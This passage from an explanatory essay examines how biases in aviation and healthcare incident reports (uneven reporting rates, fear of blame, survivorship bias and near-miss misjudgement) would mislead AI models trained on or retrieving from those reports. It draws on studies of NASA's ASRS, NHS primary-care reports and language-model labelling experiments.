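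*A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* (2025) interprets the earlier research more firmly, saying staff are significantly more likely to report events that affect white patients than those that affect Black patients. It warns that hospitals then learn unequally from harm. Developers could check their models for this disparity if reports included patients' demographic details, but most organisations' reports do not. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Racial bias can affect how patient safety events are reported*, Tim McDonald, an executive at a safety software company, says fewer than 3% of the 400 healthcare organisations he surveyed record harm together with comprehensive demographic information.

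### NASA's warning about counting reports

NASA attaches a warning to the ASRS reports it sends out. In NASA ASRS's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 reports about drones, NASA warns that the number of reports on a topic cannot "be used to infer the prevalence of that problem". ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft that strayed from their assigned altitude, which may be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near mid-air collisions may seem to cluster in one area because pilots there know more about ASRS and are more willing to report. NASA adds that these biases are not fully known or measurable.

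According to NASA ASRS, if 881 reports describe aircraft that left their assigned track, at least 881 such events took place, so a count of reports establishes a minimum. This assumes that nobody counted an event twice and that the reporters were right about what happened. In at least six of the 50 drone reports, the synopsis doesn't make clear whether the object was a drone, and one pilot thought it might have been a kite.

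Recorded flight data can give a fuller count of some events, such as the hard landings that Xu and colleagues studied. But it would not show a drone passing close to the aircraft, so for many hazards the total number of events remains unknown.

### Events multiplied by the reporting rate

The underlying problem is one multiplication. If nₖ is the number of events of type k and rₖ is the reporting rate for that type, the expected number of reports is

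xₖ = nₖ × rₖ

The record contains the number of reports, xₖ, but not the number of events or the rate at which people report them. Four hundred reports could come from 400 events with a reporting rate of 100%, 1,000 events with a rate of 40%, or 8,000 events with a rate of 5%, and the count alone can't distinguish these cases.

Suppose hazards A and B each occur 1,000 times, and staff report 40% of A events and 5% of B events. A model trained on the record receives 400 reports of A and 50 of B, so A looks eight times as common. In general,

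x_A / x_B = (n_A / n_B) × (r_A / r_B)

In this example, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the second is 8. If staff reported 5% of all events, the counts would be much too low, but A and B would still look equally common. Differences in reporting rates distort comparisons, as they did for falls and fluid overload, but a low rate alone does not.

NASA's analysts publish only some of the reports they receive, so the public database contains nₖ × rₖ × sₖ reports of type k, where sₖ is the share of those reports they publish. If analysts favor the types of event that pilots already report often, the distortion grows.

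A fine-tuned model can learn the eight-to-one ratio, and retrieval can reproduce it. A vague question such as "what should this ward worry about?" may bring back mostly reports of A, because the archive holds more of them. General models have been trained on medical texts, so they may have learned that fluid overload is a common problem even if no nurse has reported it. They may or may not use that knowledge when the prompt is full of reports about falls.

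### Why more reports of the same kind do not help

With 400 reports of A and 50 of B, the estimated ratio is 8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 11. If developers collect a hundred times as many reports under the same conditions, they will have about 40,000 and 5,000, and the interval will narrow to between 7.8 and 8.2, although the true ratio is still 1. The extra data reduces the random error but not the error from unequal reporting, so the developers become more confident in a wrong answer.

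The usual test of a model will not reveal this. Developers set aside some of the reports, train the model on the rest and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside, but the same reporting rates shaped both sets. A model that predicts eight reports of A for every report of B will do well on the test because the test reports have the same ratio.

Developers sometimes balance the training data by using equal numbers of reports of each type. In this example, that gives the right proportions only because A and B happen to be equally common. If A were three times as common as B, balancing would make A look rarer than it is. To choose the right proportions, developers need an estimate of n from outside the record, such as one from a review of patients' files.

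### When the number of reports changes

Now suppose a hospital runs a campaign about hazard B, and the reporting rate rises from 5% to 20%. Reports of B go from 50 to 200, although the number of events is still 1,000. A model that tracks trends would flag B as a fast-growing danger. Missing a real increase may be worse. If B events doubled to 2,000 while the reporting rate fell to 2%, perhaps because staff were too busy to file reports, the hospital would receive 40 reports instead of 50. The model would then classify B as a shrinking danger.

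Several hospital managers raised this ambiguity with the inspectors in the 2012 study. As'ad (2026) argues in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that it is especially serious for near misses, because workload, fear and local reporting habits suppress near-miss reports more than reports of harm. More near-miss reports can mean that care has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to speak up, and managers would want to respond very differently in each case.

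As'ad proposes that hospitals divide near-miss reports by patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day) and plot the result on a control chart, which helps to separate unusual changes from ordinary fluctuation. Dividing by patient-days is sensible, because a busier hospital will have more events. But if D is the number of patient-days, the result is

x / D = (n / D) × r

and the reporting rate is still part of it. The chart can show that a rise from 50 reports to 200 is unlikely to be chance, but it cannot show whether events or reporting increased. As'ad accepts this and recommends reading the charts alongside rates of actual harm and staff surveys about safety culture. That seems right, though the paper illustrates the method with invented data and does not test it in a hospital.

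### Risk scores

A risk score usually estimates the chance of a bad outcome in given circumstances, so it is inaccurate when reporting depends on the outcome. Suppose a hazard leads to 1,000 near misses and 10 injuries in a year, and staff report 5% of the near misses and half of the injuries. The record will contain 50 near misses and 5 injuries. A model trained on that record would estimate the chance of injury at 5 in 55, or about 9%, when the true figure is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%.

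Reporting habits can even make a harmless factor look protective. Suppose there are 1,000 events, of which 100 involve a new infusion pump and 100 injure the patient. The pump has no effect on injuries, so 10 events involve both. Staff report every event that involves the pump, because it is new, and every event that injures a patient, but nothing else. That makes 190 reports. Of the 100 reports that involve the pump, 10 describe an injury. All 90 reports that don't involve the pump describe one, since the injury was the reason for reporting them. A model that compares the two groups would learn that the pump prevents injuries. Real reporting doesn't follow such strict rules, so the error would usually be smaller, but a developer who looked only at the reports could not detect it.

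### What a model can still learn

One report is enough to show that something can happen, and often how. In one of the drone reports, a pilot on a roof balcony tried to check for flight restrictions with an app that was no longer in service. The app's link to a government website led to an error page. The pilot then checked an aviation chart, which did not mark a nearby restricted area, and flew the drone backwards over that area with its main camera pointing the other way. Police came to the balcony later that day.

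This account is useful whether one pilot made the mistake or five hundred did. Advisory AI could use it to recommend that pilots check that the app works before the flight and have another approved app ready. But the AI could not work out from the reports how much effort the FAA should put into this problem compared with others.

Descriptions are much safer than counts, but they can also mislead if the reported cases of a hazard differ from the unreported ones. Suppose a share p of events has some feature, and people report those events at rate r₁ and the others at rate r₀. The feature's share of the reports will be

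p × r₁ / (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀)

In the nursing home study, 61% of the residents who fell had been there for 100 days or less. Homes reported 46% of falls among these residents and 73% among longer-term residents. At those rates, short-stay residents account for only about half of the reported falls. A model trained on these reports and asked to describe a typical serious fall would therefore give too little weight to recent arrivals, who may fall for different reasons, such as unfamiliar surroundings.

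Many reports also contain little information about causes. Of the 19 complete incident report forms the inspectors obtained for their 2012 study, only 10 recorded whether any factors had contributed to the event and which ones. A model can summarise the other nine, but any cause it gives is likely to be a guess.

Some hazards may leave no reports at all. If a rare event happens 10 times and staff report 5% of such events, the chance that none are on record is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When a search of the archive finds nothing, advisory AI should tell the user that it found no reports, which is a much weaker claim than saying the event does not happen.

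## How does fear of blame change reports and the causes a model finds in them?

Fear of blame changes the record in three ways. Some people stay silent. Others file a report but word it to protect themselves, perhaps by describing the bad weather at length and their own decisions briefly. Still others file a report to blame someone else, or to get their side on file before a complaint arrives.

Fear of blame can lead people to stay silent, word reports to protect themselves, or accuse others, and each affects a model differently. Silence removes whole events from the reports, as it does in hospitals. Self-protective wording leaves out facts about an event, so a model is likely to give circumstances too much weight. Accusations instead push the model towards one person's failings. A developer therefore can't correct for fear of blame with a single instruction, such as telling the model to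 discount criticism of individuals.

### How the law protects pilots who report

The FAA tries to prevent silence by making a report valuable to the person who files it. Its policy is in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. If someone breaks an aviation rule, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
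- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent a report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record the violation, which would presumably count against the person for the next five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme for penalties.

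Whether or not these conditions are met, the FAA also promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they describe accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars ASRS analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Lawyers treat the waiver as insurance. Martin, who advises members of a US pilots' association, told them to file a report even if they learned of a possible problem more than 10 days after the flight. Without one, Martin warned, "you lose the opportunity to get any benefit from the program".

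The waiver of penalties brings in reports that pilots might otherwise never write, but more of some kinds than others. It most helps pilots who broke a rule by accident and whom the FAA might catch by other means. A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude while a controller is watching has a strong reason to file, while one who nearly lands on the wrong runway at an empty airfield has no penalty to avoid and would report only to help others. This may be one reason ASRS receives so many reports of altitude deviations. The waiver gives no such incentive to pilots who broke a rule on purpose or who had another violation three years ago, although they are still promised confidentiality.

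The policy probably affects which reports pilots file more than how they word them. Since the FAA does not read the narrative, a pilot gains nothing from the agency by describing a deliberate shortcut as a slip. The pilot has to prove the filing date, and the name strip that NASA returns does that. But most reports now reach ASRS through airlines, so many reporters write for their employer first and may be more guarded as a result.

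### How often medical reports blame someone

In *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, Cooper, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured blame in primary care reports from England and Wales. They randomly selected 2,679 reports dated from April 2005 to September 2013. The pool included every report of severe harm or death and was weighted toward recent years, so the sample was not fully representative. After they removed reports that did not describe a safety incident or did not concern primary care, 2,148 remained, about two thirds of them from family practices.

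One researcher searched the narratives for any judgement that a person was deficient or at fault. A system failure, such as a computer printing the wrong dose, did not count as blame. A second person independently coded 268 of the reports. The two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.81, which is high for this kind of work.

| Who was at fault, according to the reporter | Reports | Share |
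|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 766 | 36% |
| Someone else, in the view of a third party such as the patient | 128 | 6% |
| The reporter | 28 | 1% |
| The reporter, in the view of a third party | 13 | 1% |
| A person, but the source of the blame was unclear | 40 | 2% |
| No person | 1,173 | 55% |

Reporters or third parties blamed a person in 45% of the reports. For every report in the two categories that Cooper and colleagues classify as acknowledging personal responsibility, 22 reports blamed other people. Even this ratio may overstate how often reporters accepted fault. The published example of a reporter whom somebody else had blamed reads more like a defence than an admission. After a patient turned out to have a rare cancer, the reporter wrote that every clinician in the practice had seen the patient, that a thorough examination had been impossible, and that a hospital consultant had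 told the family the practice should have spotted the cancer sooner.

Another reporter described an emergency department doctor who removed a terminally ill patient's morphine pump, leaving the patient in severe pain. The reporter called this "TOTALLY UNACCEPTABLE" and blamed the doctor's lack of knowledge. Cooper and colleagues point out that the report has no information about whether the department was busy or whether the doctor had proper training or supervision. The only cause a model would find in the text is the doctor's lack of knowledge.

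These figures do not show that the blame was unfair, since some of the people named may have made serious mistakes. They also do not show whether people left their own mistakes unreported or reported them in words that blamed someone else. Suppose colleagues witness 1,000 mistakes and report 44% of them, while the people who made the mistakes report 2%. The record would then contain 440 reports about other people's mistakes and 20 about the reporter's own, which is also 22 to 1, even if every reporter wrote honestly.

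Blame also varied by subject. Reports about discharge planning blamed someone in 27 of 33 cases (82%), compared with 54% of medication reports and 18% of pressure ulcer reports. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to assign blame when judging a colleague's decision than when recording an ulcer. A model fine-tuned on such reports could learn to associate discharge problems with careless colleagues and pressure ulcers with no one, whatever the actual causes.

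Blame was more common when the patient came to no harm (54%) than when the harm was mild (42%), so reports of harmless events are not necessarily more neutral. When the main contributing factor was organisational, such as staffing levels, 56% of reports still blamed someone. In these reports, a model could reasonably identify either the staffing or the person as the cause, depending on how its developers worded the question.

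### Safety culture and reporting in the NHS

Staff who expect punishment have reason to stay silent, and several studies suggest that many NHS staff expect it. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on the English NHS, describes interviews at three ambulance trusts in which staff partly attributed poor reporting in the past to a blame culture and fear of punishment, though they said this had since improved. In focus groups on mental health care, many participants believed that incident reports were mainly for finding out who was to blame. Over half of the junior doctors interviewed for *Sources of work-related psychological distress experienced by UK-wide foundation and junior doctors* had worked somewhere that commonly blamed and shamed individuals for errors.

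Kaya, Ustebay and colleagues looked for links between safety culture and incident reporting in NHS England's staff survey and incident data. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting* (2023), a compassionate culture, violence and harassment, and work pressure all helped to predict reporting. This does not prove that culture caused the difference. Harassment, for example, could discourage people from reporting while also giving them more incidents to report. The evidence that staff fear blame is fairly strong, but none of these studies gives a good estimate of how many reports that fear prevents.

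If a hospital becomes more tolerant of mistakes, both the number and the wording of its reports may change, and a model trained on the older reports may misread the new ones.

### What ChatGPT found in pilots' reports

*Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how a language model handles such accounts. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 9,984 ASRS narratives in which NASA's analysts had named human factors as the primary problem. They asked it to choose from 12 human-factors labels, such as fatigue, distraction and communication breakdown.

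The analysts had also chosen 61% of the model's labels (a precision of 0.61). The model used every label less often than the analysts did except training and qualification, and when they disagreed, it most often gave no label. Tikayat Ray and colleagues call this cautious, and suggest that the model could not infer causes that the narrative did not state.

Labels such as fatigue, confusion or a badly designed display help explain why someone made a mistake. ChatGPT rarely chose confusion or the label for problems between people and machines. If a model is cautious with human-factors labels and reports the mistake without these explanations, the person may look more at fault.

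The researchers also asked ChatGPT which party was accountable for each event. It named the flight crew in 5,877 cases, air traffic control in 1,971, ground personnel in 805 and maintenance in 738. The prompt suggested groups of people such as these, and the researchers propose adding weather and technical failures in future work. The prompt therefore steered the model towards blaming people, in reports that analysts had already selected for human error. ASRS has no label for accountability, so the researchers checked about 1% of the reports by hand and found the model's reasoning sound.

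This study shows what an older general model extracted from incident reports. The researchers did not train the model on the reports, so the study does not show that the model learned from them to blame people. The high count for flight crews may also come from pilots describing their own mistakes, which the FAA's waiver encourages.

### One ASRS report

Tikayat Ray and colleagues discuss report 1805938, in which a lead flight attendant was worried about a passenger who would not follow the mask policy. While the aircraft was still slowing down on the runway, the attendant sounded a chime to the pilots to ask for a supervisor. A chime at that stage normally signals an emergency, and "sterile cockpit" rules forbid distracting the pilots with anything else. ChatGPT attributed the event to the flight crew, and the researchers agreed.

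Which of these statements are about the reporter depends on who wrote them, as the table shows.

| Statement | If a pilot wrote it | If the attendant wrote it | What an investigator would still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger would not follow the mask policy | Probably second-hand | First-hand, and possibly a justification | Was the passenger threatening anyone, or only refusing a mask? |
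| The attendant was overly concerned | A guess about a colleague's state of mind | Self-criticism | What had the airline told attendants to do about masks, and what happened to those who did not enforce the policy? |
| The attendant sounded the chime during the landing | An accusation about something the pilot heard | An admission | Did the attendant know the aircraft was still in a critical phase, and was there another way to call a supervisor? |
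| The chime broke the sterile cockpit rules | A judgement about a colleague | Acceptance of fault | Did it distract the pilots, and what did they do next? |

A model asked for the cause would probably answer that the attendant broke the sterile cockpit rules, and might recommend more training. That answer would match the account. But if the airline had told attendants to report such passengers before reaching the gate, training them on the sterile cockpit rules would leave them with two conflicting instructions. An investigator could check for such an instruction by asking the attendant and reading the airline's guidance.

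ChatGPT's label, "flight crew", loses more information. Tikayat Ray and colleagues used the term for everyone working on board, so it covers both the attendant who sounded the chime and the pilots who heard it. Someone who later counted the labels could easily add this event to the total for pilot error.

### Do models tend to blame people anyway?

Models also learn about blame from the rest of their training text, which includes many accounts of famous accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the term "moral crumple zone" to people who take the blame when a larger system fails. In 2018, an automated Uber car killed a cyclist whom its software had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper finds the same pattern in accounts of the Chernobyl operators and the pilots of Air France flight 447, so a model could have learned it without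 training on any incident reports.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested how 32 models assign responsibility and blame in invented scenarios and rewritten Reddit posts. In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general does not know that workers are inside one of them, but the platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the order do. The leader chooses that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates responsibility and blame separately for the general, the leader and the soldier, as high, medium, low or none. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human ratings 58% of the time, even though the researchers kept only the questions on which two psychology experts agreed.

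Yu and colleagues also altered signals inside five models. Strengthening the signal for intention, or for a duty to prevent harm, generally raised the model's ratings of responsibility and blame. Strengthening the signal for whether the person could have prevented the outcome had a much less consistent effect. That could be a serious weakness in incident analysis, where the main question is often whether a busy nurse or pilot had a real chance to act differently. But these models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

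In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to explain why people succeeded or failed. They measured the result as

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that explanation. If a model gives 0.4 to effort, 0.3 to ability, 0.2 to difficulty and 0.1 to luck, d is 0.4, so the model mostly explains the result by the person and not the situation. When the prompt described two men who had both failed at the same task, all three models put more weight on effort and ability than when it described one man alone. Incident reports often involve several people, so this could matter, but failing a programming class is a long way from giving a patient the wrong drug.

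Both studies show general tendencies. Neither tested whether incident reports had taught the models to blame people.

*Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way for models to divide responsibility for crashes filmed from a driver's point of view. A language model helped produce the labels, so a high score against them would partly reflect agreement between models. The researchers warn against treating the labels as legal truth.

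The closest example of a model learning to assign blame is one trained on accident investigations. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to label the causes of accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying. They used only the first two levels of a standard four-level classification: unsafe acts, and preconditions such as the pilot's state, the environment, planning and training. They left out the other two, reasoning that organisational causes are rare in private flying. Training rewarded the model most when its labels exactly matched the existing ones. Its rate of exact matches rose from 4% to 18%, compared with 7% for GPT-5-mini, a general model that has since been superseded.

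This model learned which causes to look for from the chosen labels, not from frightened reporters. It has no label for an organisation's contribution, however strong the evidence for one. Deliberate rule-breaking, which people have most reason to keep quiet about, was also rare in the data, so GPT-5 invented extra examples of it for the training set.

An ASRS record can contain two people's narratives of the same event, which allows a more direct test of reporters' influence. Researchers could give a model each narrative separately and count how often it identifies a different cause. If the model blamed the pilot when given the controller's narrative and the controller when given the pilot's, it would be repeating each reporter's side.

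### Do honest reporters and expert analysts correct the slant?

People who defend the use of these reports can point out that many reporters criticise themselves. A pilot with legal protection can explain a mistake in detail, including what they misread or assumed, as the drone pilot who flew backwards over a restricted area did. The low rate of self-criticism in English and Welsh primary care may therefore not apply to ASRS, though differences in the forms and the work could matter as much as the legal protection.

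Self-criticism can mislead too. A reporter who writes "I should have checked" may leave out a confusing display or a rushed schedule, because they think a good professional takes the blame or because they never noticed the problem. A model that especially trusts admissions would then miss the more useful cause.

Analysts can fill some of these gaps. When they telephone a reporter, the answers go into the public record as "callbacks". Human-factors specialists can also relabel the reports with a wider set of causes. *Project AVIAN-S* (Hinson, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on such labels. The labels have four levels, from the operator's actions and working conditions up to the influence of the facility and the agency, so the model can at least name an organisational cause. Specialists had found an average of 3.55 factors per report in more than 17,000 ASRS reports.

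For each factor, the specialists had to mark the passage in the narrative or callback that supported it. This discouraged guessing, but it also meant they could not label a staffing problem that nobody had mentioned. Analysts also disagree. Tikayat Ray and colleagues cite a study in which six people with aviation or human-factors training each labelled 400 reports and often chose different causes.

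Full investigations have more evidence, but many still focus on individuals. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. They sorted the contributing factors by level of the health system, and 47% concerned people. This category is wider than blame because it includes communication within the team and the patient's own condition. They found no contributing factors in 23% of the investigations. They rated 43% of the recommendations as weak, a category that includes training and reminders, and only about 6% as strong, meaning changes that do not rely on people behaving differently.

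A model trained on these investigations would learn from writers who knew more than the original reporters, but it might still recommend staff training far too often. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid a narrow search for culprits by telling their models to ask "why" three times and to identify the conditions behind each event, which is better than asking who was accountable.

Pushing models towards organisational causes can also go too far. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, staff said that root cause analysis often overlooked problems in the system, but that newer systems-based methods tended to neglect human error. Some thought accountability was moving from front-line staff to middle managers. Training a model to favour organisational explanations could likewise shift blame from nurses to managers without any better evidence.

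## What is missing from accounts written by people who survived?

Legal protection and a good interviewer can draw out facts that a frightened reporter would omit, but not if the person who knew them is dead. A near-miss narrative comes from someone whose recovery worked, or who was lucky. Accounts of fatal accidents usually come from investigators, who reconstruct events from wreckage, radar tracks and, if the aircraft carried any, flight recorders. A recorder can show that a pilot pulled back on the controls, but not what the pilot believed was happening.

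Survivorship bias arises because only people who survive an event can describe it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on AI design, gives the example of a study of software companies still in business. The study might find that most had expert founders and plenty of venture capital, but miss the many failed companies that had both.

### A manoeuvre that only seems to work

Suppose 150 crews face the same emergency and 100 survive, 90 of them after using a certain manoeuvre. A model trained only on the survivors' reports would probably recommend the manoeuvre, because it appears in 90% of successful recoveries. But if 45 of the 50 crews who died also used it, the manoeuvre made no difference, since 90% of each group tried it.

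The survivors' reports would look the same if the manoeuvre saved lives or cost them:

| Effect of the manoeuvre | Survivors who used it | Dead crews who used it | Survival with it | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 | 90 of 135 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Helpful | 90 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 90 of 110 (82%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Harmful | 90 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 90 of 139 (65%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |

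Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(survived | manoeuvre) = P(manoeuvre | survived) × P(survived) / P(manoeuvre)

Survivors' reports supply only the first term on the right, which is 0.9 in every row. The last term is the share of all crews that used the manoeuvre, and nobody can work that out without knowing how many of the crews who died used it.

For real flights, even the full table would not be enough to show how dangerous a manoeuvre is. If pilots save it for the worst emergencies, it will look more dangerous than it is, so an analyst would have to compare emergencies of similar severity.

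### Why adding accident reports is not enough

Adding the NTSB's reports would supply the accidents that ASRS excludes, but few of those reports describe events that caused little or no damage. In *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing*, Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025) trained several neural networks to predict how badly an aircraft was damaged from the analysis section of its NTSB report. Of their 16,919 records, 347 (2%) involved minor damage or none, 15,163 involved substantial damage, and 1,409 involved the total loss of the aircraft. The networks were about 88% to 90% accurate, which Nanyonga and colleagues compare with 25% for random guessing. But a program that always answered "substantial" would have scored 89.6%, so the networks may have learned very little about why some flights ended better than others.

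Pooling survivors' accounts with investigators' reports creates another difficulty, because the writers know different things. In the earlier example of a manoeuvre with no effect, suppose crews used it in 45 fatal cases, but investigators can establish this in only 30 because the other 15 aircraft had no recorder. If those 15 are counted as cases without the manoeuvre, the pooled reports would show 75% survival with it (90 of 120) and 33% without it (10 of 30), and a useless action would appear to save lives. A model could also learn to tell survivors from victims by style, since a survivor writes "I" and an investigator writes "the pilot".

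### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

A model can still learn about disasters from near misses if both have the same causes. Researchers call this assumption the common cause hypothesis and trace it to H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich drew a triangle with one major injury at the top, 29 minor injuries below it and 300 accidents without injury at the base, and argued that reducing the accidents without injury would also reduce major injuries.

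However, the ratio does not show whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. A factory with 300 dropped boxes, 29 cuts and one electrocution fits the triangle exactly, but better gloves might prevent the cuts and would not have prevented the electrocution. Safety professionals still often assume that the causes are shared. The International Railway Safety Council's *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) asserts that near misses "will have the same underlying causes as accidents".

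A University of Strathclyde thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), concluded that earlier studies had not tested the hypothesis properly because they confused the severity, frequency and causes of events. It compared 240 events at one British railway company in three groups: those that killed or injured someone, those that caused damage, and near misses. Analysts assigned these events 750 causes in 21 categories. The frequency of 18 categories did not differ significantly between the groups, which the thesis calls "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

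That seems a fair description, although 240 events across 21 categories could easily be too few to show real differences. The three categories that did differ were training, procedures and knowledge-based errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation. Advisory AI is quite likely to recommend changes to training and procedures, so the hypothesis's failure in these categories is a problem.

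Dutch data supported the hypothesis more clearly. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied trains that passed a red signal and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. The hypothesis is probably most plausible for this kind of event, because whether the train hits anything depends largely on whether another train is in the way.

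The evidence from aviation is more limited. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, analysed 16 French investigations of serious near misses. They mapped the factors that contributed to each event and those that protected against harm, at every level from the crew up to the regulator. They found similar numbers of both kinds of factor, at similar levels, and count this as support for the common cause hypothesis. But their sample included no accidents for comparison, and they caution that the way factors influence each other may differ between accidents, near misses and normal work.

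If the hypothesis holds for a hazard, as it did for the United and TWA flights near Dulles, a model trained on near misses can learn how accidents of that kind begin. If it fails, the model may give good advice about mishaps that rarely kill anyone but nothing useful about the deadly ones. The studies so far suggest that the hypothesis holds fairly well for some hazards, and developers should check it for each one.

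Near-miss and accident records are not interchangeable, though, even if the events in them have the same causes. Suppose hazards C and D each arise 1,000 times, and crews recover from C 990 times but from D only 100 times. Even if every surviving crew files a report, there will be almost ten times as many near-miss reports of C as of D, while D causes 900 accidents and C causes 10. The harder a hazard is to survive, the less a near-miss database contains about it. The hypothesis also doesn't cover recoveries. It can justify using near misses to find out what goes wrong, but the manoeuvre in the first example would still look useful in near-miss reports.

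### NASA's search for successful recoveries

*Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Matthews, 2025) used a language model to find out what pilots and controllers do right. The study follows the Safety-II approach, which examines how people keep operations safe as well as how they fail. Supporters of Safety-II point out that accidents are rare, so there are many more successes to study.

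Matthews, who works for a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, chose Llama-3.1-8B because it can run on local computers, which would let airlines use the method on confidential reports. The model processed 254,126 ASRS narratives from 1988 to 2024, one at a time. Its instructions were to quote any resilient behaviour, sort the quotations into four categories and leave the list blank if it found none. The prompt also included two sample sentences for each category.

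| Category | A sample from the prompt, paraphrased | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Planning extra fuel because of reported thunderstorms | 244 |
| Monitor | Inspecting the wings for possible ice | 48,359 |
| Respond | Levelling off after a collision-avoidance alert | 146,517 |
| Learn | Resolving to ask for clarification next time | 101,816 |

The model then condensed the quotations in each category into ten themes, working in batches and merging the results. The themes include "Verify Information", "Communicate Clearly" and taking evasive action to avoid collisions. Following procedures and checklists was a theme in airline reports but not in general aviation reports.

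Matthews reports no comparison with human readers and no check that the quotations were genuine or in the right category. Some of the themes suggest a check would have found problems. For runway events, the model listed failure to follow air traffic control's instructions as a resilient response, and "Overconfidence and Arrogance" under learning. The totals are therefore best treated as the result of a rough first sort.

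The tiny number for anticipation may partly reflect the model or the prompt. But a crew that carries extra fuel, flies around a storm and lands on time usually has nothing to report. ASRS would then lack the most complete successes as well as the worst failures. An American Airlines programme fills some of this gap by having trained pilots observe ordinary flights from a spare cockpit seat, although Matthews notes that they can cover only a limited number.

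The "learn" category has a different weakness. When a pilot writes "next time I will ask", the report cannot show whether the pilot kept that resolution or whether it helped.

Communicating with air traffic control was a theme in all five of the most common event types. It is surely good practice, but like the manoeuvre that 90% of everyone used, it may be just as common among crews who crashed. The TWA crew near Dulles were also talking to controllers, and misunderstood them. Matthews suggests applying the method to NTSB accident reports, which would start to provide the missing comparison.

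On its own, a collection of successful recoveries is useful mainly as a list of possibilities. It can show that crews have survived a given failure, what they noticed first, and which options they considered. A trainer could turn that into a simulator exercise and compare crews who use different responses. The collection cannot show which response works best, how often it fails, or whether the crew would have survived by doing nothing.

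Failures can supply some of this information. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study by Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training made its predictions more accurate. Chemists have an advantage here because they can describe a failed reaction as fully as a successful one.

### People often treat a near miss as a success

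On 5 March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach called a "slam dunk". According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls*, that approach had worked before, even though the runway is relatively short for a Boeing 737. Each earlier landing could have served as a warning or evidence that the approach was safe.

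In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested which of these lessons people draw. They first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different, although only chance had separated the near miss from the failure.

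In a second set of studies, participants chose between safer and riskier options. In one simulation, students planned daily operations that could damage a vehicle's wheels, and their payoffs depended on the results. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

Some of this could be rational. Suppose someone thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, for an average of 30%. After one escape, Bayes' rule lowers the average to about 24%. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fully account for the results. People who knew of a near miss felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

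A later study found a similar effect among experts. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that risk analysts and members of the public who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance than others and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. If a model summarises a report as "the crew landed safely", its readers could therefore be less careful than if it had written "the crew narrowly missed the mountain", even though both are true.

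The effect does not appear in every study. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, found that pilots also judged decisions that led to a close call much like those that ended well. But the outcome they read about did not appear to change their own later decisions, although the study was large enough that the researchers expected to detect an effect. There is stronger evidence that people judge near misses too kindly than that pilots then fly less safely.

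According to Georgetown University, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found in data from 1990 to 2007 that airlines improved after near misses of a recognised type that had already caused accidents. The airlines may have missed the lessons of other types. A model that learns from past decisions which reports matter could miss those lessons too.

### Has anyone tested this in models?

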